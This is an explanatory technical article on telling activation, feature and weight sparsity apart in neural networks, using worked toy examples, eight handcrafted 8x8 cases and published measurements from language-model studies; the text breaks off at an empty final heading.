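# How to tell activation sparsity, feature sparsity and weight sparsity apart in neural networks

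## What each kind of sparsity counts

In the study of neural networks, a set of numbers is sparse when most of them are zero. The literature uses the word for three different sets. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that afterwards stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Researchers who want to explain what a network computes often describe its activations as mixtures of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". The third set is the amounts of each feature in the mixture.

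Engineers and interpretability researchers both like zeros, but they often count different things. Engineers like zeros because a computer doesn't have to store them or multiply by them. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, found that removing weights can shrink a model by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network arrives at its outputs, like zeros because they leave fewer parts to examine.

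### One block with two layers of weights

A single small formula is enough to define all three kinds:

f(x) = V·ReLU(Kx)

Here x is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the input. K is a matrix of weights with one row for each hidden unit, or neuron, and multiplying K by x gives each neuron a weighted sum of the input's entries. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The resulting vector, h = ReLU(Kx), holds one number per neuron, and a neuron fires when its number is above zero. The second matrix, V, combines these numbers into the block's output.

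Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains a block of this type or a close relative and applies it separately to every token (a word or fragment of a word). The letters K and V follow *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which adopts an earlier interpretation of the block as a memory. In this interpretation, each row of K is a key that an input may match, and the corresponding column of V is the value that the block adds to its output when the input matches. Real blocks usually also add constant terms, which the definitions below do not need.

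Take a block with two input entries and four neurons:

- K has the rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, −3).
- V has the rows (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1, 0).

For the input x = (1, 2) the four sums are 2, 2, 3 and −5, so h = (2, 2, 3, 0). For x = (1, −1) they are 2, −1, −3 and 4, so h = (2, 0, 0, 4).

### Activation sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons with zero output on a given input:

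activation sparsity of x = (number of zeros in ReLU(Kx)) / (number of neurons)

In the example, activation sparsity is 25% for the input (1, 2) and 50% for (1, −1), with the same weights. Published figures are therefore averages over many inputs. *BitSparse* (2026) reports a mean of 92.73% for the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. (The model squares the output of the ReLU, which leaves zeros unchanged.) Sparsity also varies from token to token. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that the fewest neurons fired on pieces of web links, such as "doi" and "nih", and on the stems of contractions, such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to predict.

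An average sparsity of 90% can also describe either a layer where the same 90% of neurons are silent on every input, and could be removed without effect, or one where a different 10% fire each time. Peng and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, note that every neuron fires on some sample, which rules out dead neurons as a general explanation for the sparsity.

The formula has to be adjusted when no output is exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that most current language models use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and produce many small values but hardly any true zeros. They keep the largest entries of the vector until these make up a chosen fraction p of the total magnitude, and count the rest as zero. If the outputs are 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 and p = 0.9, the entries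 6 and 3 are enough, so the sparsity is 50%. If p is raised to 0.95, a third entry has to be kept and the sparsity falls to 25%. A sparsity figure for a model without ReLU is therefore incomplete without the cut-off.

### Feature sparsity

Counting features requires an assumption about what a feature is inside the network. The usual one comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*: each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space whose points are the possible values of h. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength with which its feature is present:

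h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

feature sparsity of x = (number of coefficients aᵢ equal to zero) / m

The directions dᵢ don't have to line up with neurons, and m can be larger than the number of neurons. Both affect the sparsity figure. Suppose the assumed list has five features, one for each of the four neurons and a fifth with the direction (1, 1, 0, 0). The activation h = (2, 2, 3, 0) is then the sum of 2, 2 and 3 units of the first three directions, which leaves two of the five coefficients at zero, or 40%. It is also the sum of 2 units of the fifth direction and 3 units of the third, which leaves three at zero, or 60%. Since both sums give the same h, whoever reports the figure has to adopt a rule for choosing the coefficients, typically one that favors few nonzero coefficients.

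The length of the list matters just as much. Adding 95 features that are absent from this input would make the second decomposition 98% sparse, with the same two features active. The number of active features, often written L0 (the count of nonzero entries), is therefore more informative than the percentage.

Elhage and colleagues avoided these difficulties by generating their own data. In their experiments, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so they chose the sparsity, S, themselves. With 80 features and S = 0.9, an average of eight features are active per input. A trained language model has no ready-made list of features, and the same researchers acknowledge that even a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to write down. In practice, researchers usually get the list from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to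 rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, so the measured feature sparsity is an estimate that depends on that second network.

### Weight sparsity

Weight sparsity is the share of zeros in the matrices themselves:

weight sparsity = (number of zeros in K and V) / (number of entries in K and V)

In the example, K has two zeros and V has four, so 6 of the 16 entries, or 37.5%, are zero. The formula does not involve the input. On this basis, Hoefler and colleagues distinguish model sparsity, whose pattern of zeros is the same on every pass through the network, from ephemeral sparsity, which arises anew for each input, as it does with ReLU.

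In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues took weight sparsity to an extreme in small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, and in their sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They distinguish this from a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through a few of its many blocks of weights. They class a mixture of experts as weight-dense because nearly all of its weights are nonzero, even though most are idle on any one token.

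### Why the axes matter

Whether a weight is zero depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the input vector's axes by 45 degrees, using a rotation matrix Q, x becomes Qx. We can compensate by replacing K with KQᵀ and V with QV, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. Each neuron then receives the same sum as before, because KQᵀ·Qx = Kx, and the block outputs Q·f(x), which is the old output in the new axes. In the example, all sixteen weights are now nonzero. The first row of K, for instance, has changed from (2, 0) to (√2, √2). Weight sparsity has dropped from 37.5% to 0%, while the function is the same and activation sparsity is unchanged on every input.

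The trick works on whole transformers. Their blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running vector to which each block adds its output, and rotating that vector is equivalent to rotating each output before adding it. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) go through the steps in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*. The only possible obstacle is the normalisation between blocks. RMSNorm, which rescales a vector by its overall size, commutes with any rotation. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out one direction, so a model that uses it has to be rewritten first. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing language models at low numerical precision, relies on the same invariance. A weight sparsity figure therefore describes the particular weights stored for a network, and a different set with far fewer zeros can compute the same thing.

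This freedom does not extend to neurons. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so rotating before it and rotating after it give different results. Rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees and then applying ReLU gives (√2, 0), while applying ReLU first gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). Reordering the neurons gives the same result before or after ReLU, a fact that *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses in a proof about disguising a model's activations. But reordering does not change the number of zeros. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for directions in such a basis. One can still write h in other axes, but most of its zeros will generally disappear, and the count will no longer be a count of neurons.

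### Superposition

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and there may be more features than neurons. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal. The simplest example stores two features in a single number, z = a₁ − a₂. A later layer can recover the first as ReLU(z) and the second as ReLU(−z), and both values are exact as long as only one feature is present. If both are present, they interfere: strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 are recovered as 0.3 and 0. Under the data model of Elhage and colleagues, both features are present on 1% of inputs when S = 0.9 and on practically all inputs when S = 0. Feature sparsity makes this interference rare enough for superposition to be worthwhile. When these researchers trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions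 and reconstruct them, networks whose features were always present represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. With sparse features, the networks represented more, and in related runs opposed pairs like the one above were the first arrangement to appear. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how far such results apply to real networks.

### Polysemantic neurons

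A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it occurs. Superposition implies polysemanticity, because when features outnumber neurons and each has its own direction, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent just two features, with the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, yet there are no more features than dimensions, and a linear formula recovers each feature's strength exactly (the first is two-thirds of the first neuron's output minus one-third of the second's). The neurons are polysemantic only because the features' directions don't line up with individual neurons. A list of polysemantic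 neurons is therefore weak evidence about how many features a layer represents, and no evidence about how many are active at once.

### Where the words mislead

"Activation sparsity" is the most confusing term. In work on efficient inference, such as that of Szatkowski and colleagues, it refers to hidden values at or near zero, and so to inactive neurons. Some interpretability researchers use it to mean that each feature activates only occasionally, which is feature sparsity as defined above. A paper's field is not enough to determine which meaning applies. Gao and colleagues write about interpretability, but the "activation sparsity" they impose, with 1 value in 4 nonzero, concerns the outputs of individual units, including neurons and attention channels. "Circuit sparsity" refers to another quantity, the number of direct connections between features or units.

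The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Peng and colleagues use "hidden features" for whole activation vectors, while Hoefler and colleagues use "feature vector" for the raw input. L0 is ambiguous in the same way as a bare percentage, since Peng and colleagues apply it to neuron outputs and Gao and colleagues apply it to weights. In the results of Thrash and colleagues, a column headed "Sparsity" gives the degree of compression, from 0% to 30%. Their method deletes entire directions of the residual stream, leaving smaller, dense matrices.

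Papers also differ in whether a sparsity figure gives the share of zeros or of nonzeros. *Sparling* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) defines density as the share of nonzero activations and sparsity as one minus density, so "90% sparse" and "10% dense" mean the same thing. In one of its image tasks, an average of 4.5 digits occupies a grid of 100,000 possible entries, for a density of 0.0045% and a sparsity of 99.9955%. Peng and colleagues, however, write of a "sparsity of 10% or 20% non-zero activations", where the percentages are densities. The choice of scale also affects how large an improvement appears, since halving the nonzero share from 10% to 5% is a 50% improvement in density but raises sparsity only from 90% to 95%.

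Three questions clear up most of these cases.

1. What is counted? An answer names the objects and the total: neurons in the feed-forward layers, features on a stated list, or entries of the weight matrices. It also gives the cut-off below which a value passes for zero, and makes plain whether the number is the share of zeros or of nonzeros.
2. Over which inputs? For neurons and features the answer should name the data and say whether the figure is an average or a worst case. *BitSparse* supplies both for Nemotron-H-8B: the mean is 92.73% over 256 batches of text, and the least sparse batch still averages 91.76%. For weights the right answer is that no inputs are involved.
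3. In which basis? Neuron outputs come with axes that the nonlinearity fixes. For weights the axes are those of the stored network, and for features they are the assumed directions, together with the rule that picks the coefficients. The residual stream has neither privileged axes nor, as a rule, exact zeros. Gao and colleagues accordingly measured its sparsity by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much larger than the rest, and that figure too would change if someone rotated the axes.

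## Eight small networks that separate the three kinds

Any one of the three kinds of sparsity can occur without the other two, and any two can occur without the third. A trained language model is a poor place to prove this, because nobody has a complete list of its features. A layer with eight inputs and eight neurons is small enough to check by hand:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

This is the first half of the block defined earlier, with W in place of K and a constant bias b added to each neuron's sum before the ReLU. In the examples below, all eight neurons share the same bias, so b = −7 lowers every sum by 7. Each entry of x is the strength of one feature, and a feature is active if its entry isn't zero. There are eight features and eight neurons here, although real networks may have more features than neurons.

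W has 64 entries. Four of the examples use the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each feature reaches only its own neuron. Two use the 8×8 Hadamard matrix H, whose entries are all 1 or −1 (here written as signs):

```
+ + + + + + + +
+ - + - + - + -
+ + - - + + - -
+ - - + + - - +
+ + + + - - - -
+ - + - - + - +
+ + - - - - + +
+ - - + - + + -
```

Any two different rows of H agree in four places and disagree in four, so their dot product is 0, while the dot product of a row with itself is 8. The same holds for the columns. *QuaRot* builds its matrices with the same recursion that produces H. The recursion starts from the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each doubling places four copies of the current matrix in a square and flips the signs of the lower right copy. Dividing H by √8 turns it into a rotation.

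| Case | W | b | Input | Active features (of 8) | Firing neurons (of 8) | Nonzero weights (of 64) | What is sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 0 | one feature at 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | all three |
| 2 | H | 0 | one feature at 1 | 1 | 4.5 on average | 64 | features |
| 3 | I | 0 | all features at 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | weights |
| 4 | H | −7 | a row of H | 8 | 1 | 64 | neurons |
| 5 | 1 on the diagonal, −0.1 elsewhere | 0 | one feature at 1 | 1 | 1 | 64 | neurons and features |
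| 6 | I | −0.9 | one feature at 1, seven at 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 8 | neurons and weights |
| 7 | I | 0.1 | one feature at 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | features and weights |
| 8 | all entries 1 | 0 | all features at 1 | 8 | 8 | 64 | none |

The table has one row for each of the eight combinations of the three kinds of sparsity. Wherever it lists something as sparse, one in eight values is nonzero. Cases 2 and 7 show that sparse features don't force most neurons to stay silent. Case 7 has sparse weights too, and all of its neurons still fire. The table's weight counts exclude biases. Including them would change case 7 from 8 nonzero numbers out of 64 to 16 out of 72, which is still 78% zeros.

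### Case 2: one feature, several neurons

Suppose that only the third feature is active. Multiplying H by x then picks out the third column of H, and the ReLU removes the negative entries:

```
x  = (0, 0,  1,  0, 0, 0,  0,  0)
Hx = (1, 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, -1, -1)
h  = (1, 1,  0,  0, 1, 1,  0,  0)
```

Four neurons fire for each feature except the first, whose column contains eight ones instead of four, so the average over the features is (8 + 7 × 4)/8 = 4.5. If 4.5 out of 8 seems too sparse for a counterexample, setting b to 2 changes the outputs from 1 and 0 to 3 and 1, so every neuron fires on every input.

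Each neuron also responds to at least four features, so all eight are polysemantic even though the features don't outnumber the neurons. This resembles real language models, where neurons that correspond to clean features seem to be rare, according to Elhage and colleagues.

Before the ReLU, the eight values look dense only because of the axes. If we rotate Hx by multiplying it by H/√8, we get

(0, 0, √8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

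and seven of the eight values are zero again. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on how networks spread information over neurons, calls a code that differs from a simple one only by a rotation distributed in a "trivial" sense. Few rotations would work as well as H/√8, however. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, when examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time, most rotations destroy the sparsity. A rotation chosen at random would almost certainly leave all eight values nonzero.

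The rotation does not change how many neurons fire in the original layer. Rotating before the ReLU would leave only one neuron firing, but that would be a different layer, with weight matrix √8·I, which is case 1 with larger weights. Rotating after the ReLU gives (√2, 0, √2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so two nonzero numbers can describe h even though four neurons had to fire to produce it.

Engineers use both directions of this rotation in language models. Going from x to Hx spreads one large value over all the coordinates. This helps when a model stores its activations at low precision, because a single outlier would otherwise force a coarse rounding step on every other value. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) measured the ratio of the largest value to the root mean square in the inputs to a model's weight matrices. The ratio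 was between 7 and 47 without rotation and between 3.5 and 3.9 after a full Hadamard rotation. In case 2, it falls from 2.8 for x to 1 for Hx.

The reverse direction helps to skip computation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *La RoSA*, rotate activations onto the axes along which they vary most, set the smallest entries to zero and then undo the rotation. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RoShift*, measured the effect of such a rotation on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On the original axes, half of the coordinates held 49.5% of the variance, about as expected if all axes mattered equally. After the rotation, the leading half held 83.7%. With half of the entries set to zero, the rotation reduced the output error from 2.11% to 1.33%, and a rotation that also took the weights into account reduced it to 0.70%. *RoShift* cannot carry the rotation past the nonlinearity, for the same reason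 as in case 2.

In theory, the residual stream has no privileged axes, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some of its coordinates are special in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates for each coordinate separately.

### Case 4: eight features, one neuron

Here the input is one of the rows of H, for example the third:

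```
x      = ( 1,  1, -1, -1,  1,  1, -1, -1)
Hx     = ( 0,  0,  8,  0,  0,  0,  0,  0)
Hx - 7 = (-7, -7,  1, -7, -7, -7, -7, -7)
h      = ( 0,  0,  1,  0,  0,  0,  0,  0)
```

All eight entries of x are nonzero, so all eight features are active (a strength of −1 counts as active). Only the neuron whose weights match the input fires.

The bias doesn't change the count on exact rows, because the other seven sums are already zero, but it matters for near misses. If we flip the sign of the last entry of x, the matching sum drops from 8 to 6 and the others become 2 or −2. Five neurons would then fire with b = 0, but none fires with b = −7, so with that bias each neuron detects only one exact pattern.

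The nearest real counterpart to case 4 is a lookup table. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) describe a naive way for a language model to memorise text, using one neuron for each sequence. They call it extremely inefficient, so case 4 is better read as an illustration of memorisation than as evidence of where models store memorised text.

The count of eight features depends on treating each entry of x as a feature. The layer only ever receives eight different inputs, so we could instead treat "row 3 is present" as a feature. Each row is a direction in input space, and x is one unit of the third direction and none of the other seven, so only one feature is active. The network then has the same pattern as case 5, with sparse features, sparse neurons and dense weights. If we also rewrite the input on these new axes, row 3 becomes (0,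 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the weight matrix that gives the same outputs is 8·I. Features, neurons and weights are then all sparse, as in case 1, and one neuron fires, as it does under the other two descriptions.

Case 4 is a clearer example of dense features if each entry of x is independently 1 or −1, so that all 256 sign patterns are equally likely. Eight signs are then enough to describe any input, while a list with one feature per pattern would need 256 items. The neuron activations become even sparser, because 8 of the 256 patterns activate one neuron each and the other 248 activate none. The layer can't distinguish those 248 patterns, so it would be of little use to a later layer, but it shows that few neurons can fire while many independent features are active.

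Being able to read a feature from the neurons doesn't show which description is right. In case 4, H·h equals x, so a linear formula recovers all eight input entries from an output with a single nonzero value. Olah discusses the same problem with colored shapes. If each combination, such as a red circle, has its own neuron, a linear formula can detect "red", but Olah thinks we shouldn't interpret the code as having a "red" feature. If each color and each shape has its own neuron, the same red circle activates two features.

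Whether the features or the training examples form a regular pattern can depend on the amount of training data. Henighan and colleagues trained small networks to compress 10,000 sparse features into two dimensions. With few training examples, the vectors for individual examples formed regular polygons, while the feature directions looked messy. With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. The researchers distinguish between "single data point features" and "generalizing features". They expect their account of memorisation to be too simple, even if it points at something useful. Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment, found that the generalizing features appeared once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times.

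Sparse autoencoders can also switch descriptions, because training rewards them for using few latents. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of two features, "short" and "starts with S". The autoencoder can merge the second direction into a latent for the first, so that one latent fires instead of two and the reconstruction stays perfect. Whether this is an error depends on what the true features are, which people can dispute even for artificial data. In the experiments of *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, a LessWrong post, each example combined one of two x features with one of two y features, and the autoencoders tended to learn the combinations. A commenter replied that the training data contained no information about the axes the experimenters had chosen. One of the experimenters conceded that the actual features in the first of their two datasets were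 not the ones they had intended.

### Case 7: one feature, every neuron slightly on

With W = I and a small positive bias, the active feature reaches only its own neuron, but the bias keeps the other seven above zero:

```
x       = (0,   0,   1,   0,   0,   0,   0,   0  )
Wx      = (0,   0,   1,   0,   0,   0,   0,   0  )
Wx + b  = (0.1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)
h       = (0.1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)
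```

All eight inputs to the ReLU are positive, so all eight neurons fire. Only one of them appears to matter, and a cut-off of 0.2 would leave just that one. The relative cut-off described earlier keeps one neuron at p = 0.6 but seven at p = 0.9, because the large output is 1.1 out of a total of 1.8, or about 61%. If b is raised to 10, the large output becomes 11 and the others become 10, so no cut-off near zero silences any neuron.

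Subtracting each neuron's median output works at any bias. In case 7, each neuron outputs 0.1 on seven of the eight possible inputs, so its median is 0.1. Subtracting that from each entry of h gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Most current language models also rarely produce exact zeros, because their activation functions are smooth. Song and colleagues found that with SiLU, one of these functions, a neuron's median output is not zero and varies little between text samples. They therefore measure each median once and subtract it from later outputs, which moves many more values close to zero.

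Subtracting the medians changes the block's output unless the block adds a correction. For the simple block V·h, the correction is V·m, where m holds the medians, because V·h = V·(h − m) + V·m. This is a constant vector that can be computed in advance. Song and colleagues study models with gated blocks, which multiply each neuron's output by a second number that depends on the input, so the correction depends on the input too. They compute it with one additional matrix, which has fewer entries than the block's other weight matrices combined. Together with their rotation, this raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points over TEAL, a method that removes small activations without shifting them first, when both methods set half of the values to zero, and by 3.3 points at 60%. These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the subtraction alone.

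### The remaining cases and the limits of the table

The table proves that no kind of sparsity logically implies another. It doesn't show how often trained networks fall into each case, because the weights, biases and inputs are all hand-picked. Training may well link the kinds anyway. For example, in the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, the closest real counterpart to case 1, activations in the residual stream became sparser as the researchers increased weight sparsity.

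Case 3 resembles a network that processes photographs after most of its weights have been pruned, if we count each pixel's brightness as a feature. Nearly every pixel is nonzero, and pruning the weights doesn't change that.

An ordinary transformer with ReLU is closest to case 5. Its weights are dense, yet Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found a high degree of activation sparsity in such models. The −0.1 weights in case 5 show how this can happen. When one feature is active, they make seven sums slightly negative, and the ReLU turns any negative sum into exactly zero. Elhage and colleagues describe negative interference as free when a single feature is active, and note that a negative bias can have the same effect on small positive interference. If the off-diagonal weights were 0.1, all eight neurons would fire, but b = −0.1 would silence seven of them again. When more features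 are active, the negative interference also lowers the outputs of the matching neurons. With two features at 1, the two matching neurons output 0.9 each, and with all eight at 1, every neuron outputs 0.3.

Case 6 resembles a detector with a threshold above the background noise. The seven features at 0.5 are active by the definition used here, but the bias removes them before they reach the output. Someone who regards values up to 0.5 as noise would count one active feature and put the network in case 1. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, negative biases also let the network discard small amounts of noise.

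Case 8 represents a dense layer that processes dense data, although it exaggerates the redundancy. All eight neurons compute the same sum and output 8, so one neuron could replace them all if the next layer used the sum of their outgoing weights. This redundancy doesn't show up in any of the three sparsity figures.

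## Counting the neurons that fire, and what a low count shows

Counting the neurons that fire doesn't require a list of features. In a network with ReLU, it only takes numbers that the network computes anyway:

1. Pick a layer and record its hidden vector h, after the nonlinearity and before the multiplication by V.
2. Run many tokens through the network, drawn from the kind of text the claim is about. Leave out padding, the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long.
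3. Arrange the outputs in a table with one row per token and one column per neuron, and count the nonzero entries in each row and each column.

With four tokens and four neurons, the result might look like this:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neurons firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Token 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
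| Token 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 50% |
| Tokens on which it fires | 100% | 25% | 25% | 0% | average 37.5% |

The terms population sparsity and lifetime sparsity come from neuroscience. Population sparsity is the share of neurons that are inactive on a given token (a row), and lifetime sparsity is the share of tokens on which a given neuron is inactive (a column). Activation sparsity, as defined earlier, is population sparsity.

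The two averages are always equal, because both divide the same number of zeros by the same number of entries. In the example, both are 62.5%. This average can't show whether the neurons take turns. Only the separate column counts show that neuron 1 fires on every token and neuron 4 never fires.

### Both counts in one model

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2023, first released in 2022), Li, You and colleagues counted the neurons that fired in T5-Base before and after training. T5-Base is an older language model with ReLU, 24 layers and 3,072 neurons per layer. The researchers trained it to fill in deleted passages of web text. Before training, about 50% of the neurons fired on each token, as expected, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often. After training, the average was 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer.

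The share of neurons firing ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. Across the models in the study, the first and last few layers tended to be denser than those in the middle, so a figure from one layer is a poor guide to the rest. The share was almost the same on training text and new text.

To count how often each neuron fired, Li and colleagues ran 800 passages of 512 tokens, or 409,600 tokens in total, through a publicly available T5-Base. In the first encoder layer, a few neurons fired on about half of the tokens, while around 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than 10%. No neuron was dead, since even the least active one fired on about 0.001% of the tokens. The other layers showed a similar pattern.

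A neuron that fires on 0.001% of tokens fires on only about four out of 409,600, so detecting it takes a large sample. If a neuron fires on a fraction q of tokens, the chance that it stays silent on all N independent tokens in a sample is (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.001% and N = 10,000, that is about 90%, so a count over 10,000 tokens would usually class this neuron as dead. Even with 409,600 tokens, the chance is almost 2%. Neighbouring tokens also come from the same passage and tend to activate the same neurons, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count. A report that calls a neuron dead should always state the size and type of the sample. A low count also doesn't show that a neuron can be removed, since the neuron may matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires.

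### When no output is exactly zero

The smoother functions in most current language models shrink negative sums but produce hardly any exact zeros. SiLU, for example, divides z by 1 + e^(−z), which turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than z, which turns −1 into −0.16 and −3 into −0.004.

One solution is to train the model with ReLU so that it produces zeros to count. Li and colleagues did this with ViT, an image classifier that normally uses GELU, and its accuracy fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. If the model is already trained, the count needs a cut-off for what counts as zero.

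Using a cut-off also requires choosing which number to compare with it. Most current models use gated blocks, typically SwiGLU, which compute two sums for each neuron, g and u, and pass on the product u·SiLU(g). If one neuron has a gate value SiLU(g) of 0.05 and u = 20, and another has a gate value of 3 and u = 0.01, the products are 1 and 0.03. A cut-off of 0.1 on the gate value would discard the first neuron and keep the second, although the first passes on a much larger value. The next matrix receives the product, so the product is the natural equivalent of a neuron's output in a simple block.

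The sign of an output also matters. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparsing Law* that a rule discarding everything below a small positive number would discard substantial negative outputs in a SiLU model. Using absolute values avoids this, but it is hard to find one cut-off that suits every layer. Papers from 2025 and 2026 deal with this problem in three ways.

Luo and colleagues calculate what each neuron adds to the block's output by multiplying the neuron's product by its column of the output matrix. They skip the neurons with the smallest contributions and measure the resulting error relative to the size of the full output. They choose a separate cut-off for each layer so that this relative error is the same in all layers. They then raise the permitted error until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 1% higher than with all neurons. The sparsity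 is the share of neurons skipped at that point.

Szatkowski and colleagues use the rule described earlier, which keeps the largest entries until they make up a fraction p of the total magnitude. They lower p until the model's average accuracy over nine question-answering and language tasks falls to 99% of its original value. They call the sparsity at this point critical sparsity.

In *Prox*, a method for speeding up SwiGLU models, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the sparsity first and then use sample data to find a cut-off for each layer that produces it. In a preliminary experiment, they assumed the exact products were known in advance and dropped the smallest 70%. Perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested.

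| Source | Models | Condition | Share of neurons skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | own ReLU models, 0.1 to 2.4 billion parameters | perplexity up 1% | 92–94% |
| Luo and colleagues | own SiLU models, 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters | perplexity up 1% | 59–62% |
| Szatkowski and colleagues | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | 99% of accuracy retained | 50–74% |
| Szatkowski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1 to 8 billion parameters | 99% of accuracy retained | 44–52% |
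| Szatkowski and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | 99% of accuracy retained | 47–72% |
| Liu and colleagues | SwiGLU models from several families | sparsity fixed in advance | 70% |

The first two rows give limits that Luo and colleagues extrapolated to infinite training data. The figures from Szatkowski and colleagues are for models before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning can change the result. In the largest Gemma 3 model, it raised critical sparsity from 74% to 84%.

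The first five rows measure how much sparsity a model tolerates, and the last shows a setting the researchers picked, so none of these percentages is a count of zeros. The difference matters even for ReLU models, where both types of count are possible. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the method of Luo and colleagues gave 61% fewer active neurons than a count of nonzero outputs. A drop of that size would turn 18% active into 7%. Many neurons fire so weakly that skipping them barely matters, so two papers can correctly report very different sparsity for the same ReLU model.

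Tolerance also depends on the task and the vector. Szatkowski and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, and found a critical sparsity of 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but only 51% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In Llama-3.1-8B, critical sparsity was 52% for the products but 28% for the gate values alone. A reader who doesn't know that "activation sparsity of 28%" refers to the gate would underestimate how many neurons the model can do without on a typical token.

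The sources disagree about whether larger models are sparser. Li and colleagues found that a lower percentage of neurons fire in wider T5 models, although the number that fire is higher. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that critical sparsity tends to increase with size. Luo and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth roughly constant and extrapolated to unlimited data. They found that the share of active neurons in this limit hardly depends on size. Between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, it rose by 1.7 percentage points in ReLU models and fell by 2.7 points in SiLU models. The results may be compatible, because the other two groups compared models after a finite amount of training, and Luo and colleagues found that small models approach their limit sooner. But they don't support a general rule that sparsity grows with scale.

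### What the count saves

A low count is good evidence that a network does unnecessary arithmetic. If only s of a layer's neurons have nonzero outputs, multiplying by V requires only those s columns. In T5-Base, that means about 83 columns instead of 3,072.

Skipping 97.3% of the work in V saves just under half of the block's multiplications, because K has as many entries as V and the network normally has to compute Kx in full before it knows which sums are negative. The block therefore doesn't become 37 times faster. Szatkowski and colleagues note that in a gated block, computing the products takes more than two-thirds of the work. Skipping 70% of the neurons after that point would save less than a quarter of the total.

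Larger savings require predicting, with little computation, which neurons will matter. *Prox* predicts this using low-precision versions of the first two matrices, then computes the selected neurons exactly. The prediction only has to rank the neurons by magnitude roughly correctly. In one layer of the language model Qwen3-8B, a simple version selected about 82% of the neurons that would have been selected using the exact values. The full method of Liu and colleagues generated text up to 1.99 times as fast with the equivalent of 70% of the block's work removed.

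Speed also depends on the hardware and software, so a sparsity percentage can't replace a timing. Li and colleagues forced sparsity on their models by keeping only the k largest outputs in each layer, but the largest T5 model ran only about 10% faster on Google's TPU chips, which are built for dense matrices. Luo and colleagues report that their ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters ran 4.1 times as fast. They compared a program designed to exploit sparsity with one that ignores it, so other differences between the programs may have contributed to the speedup.

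### Sparse firing on random data

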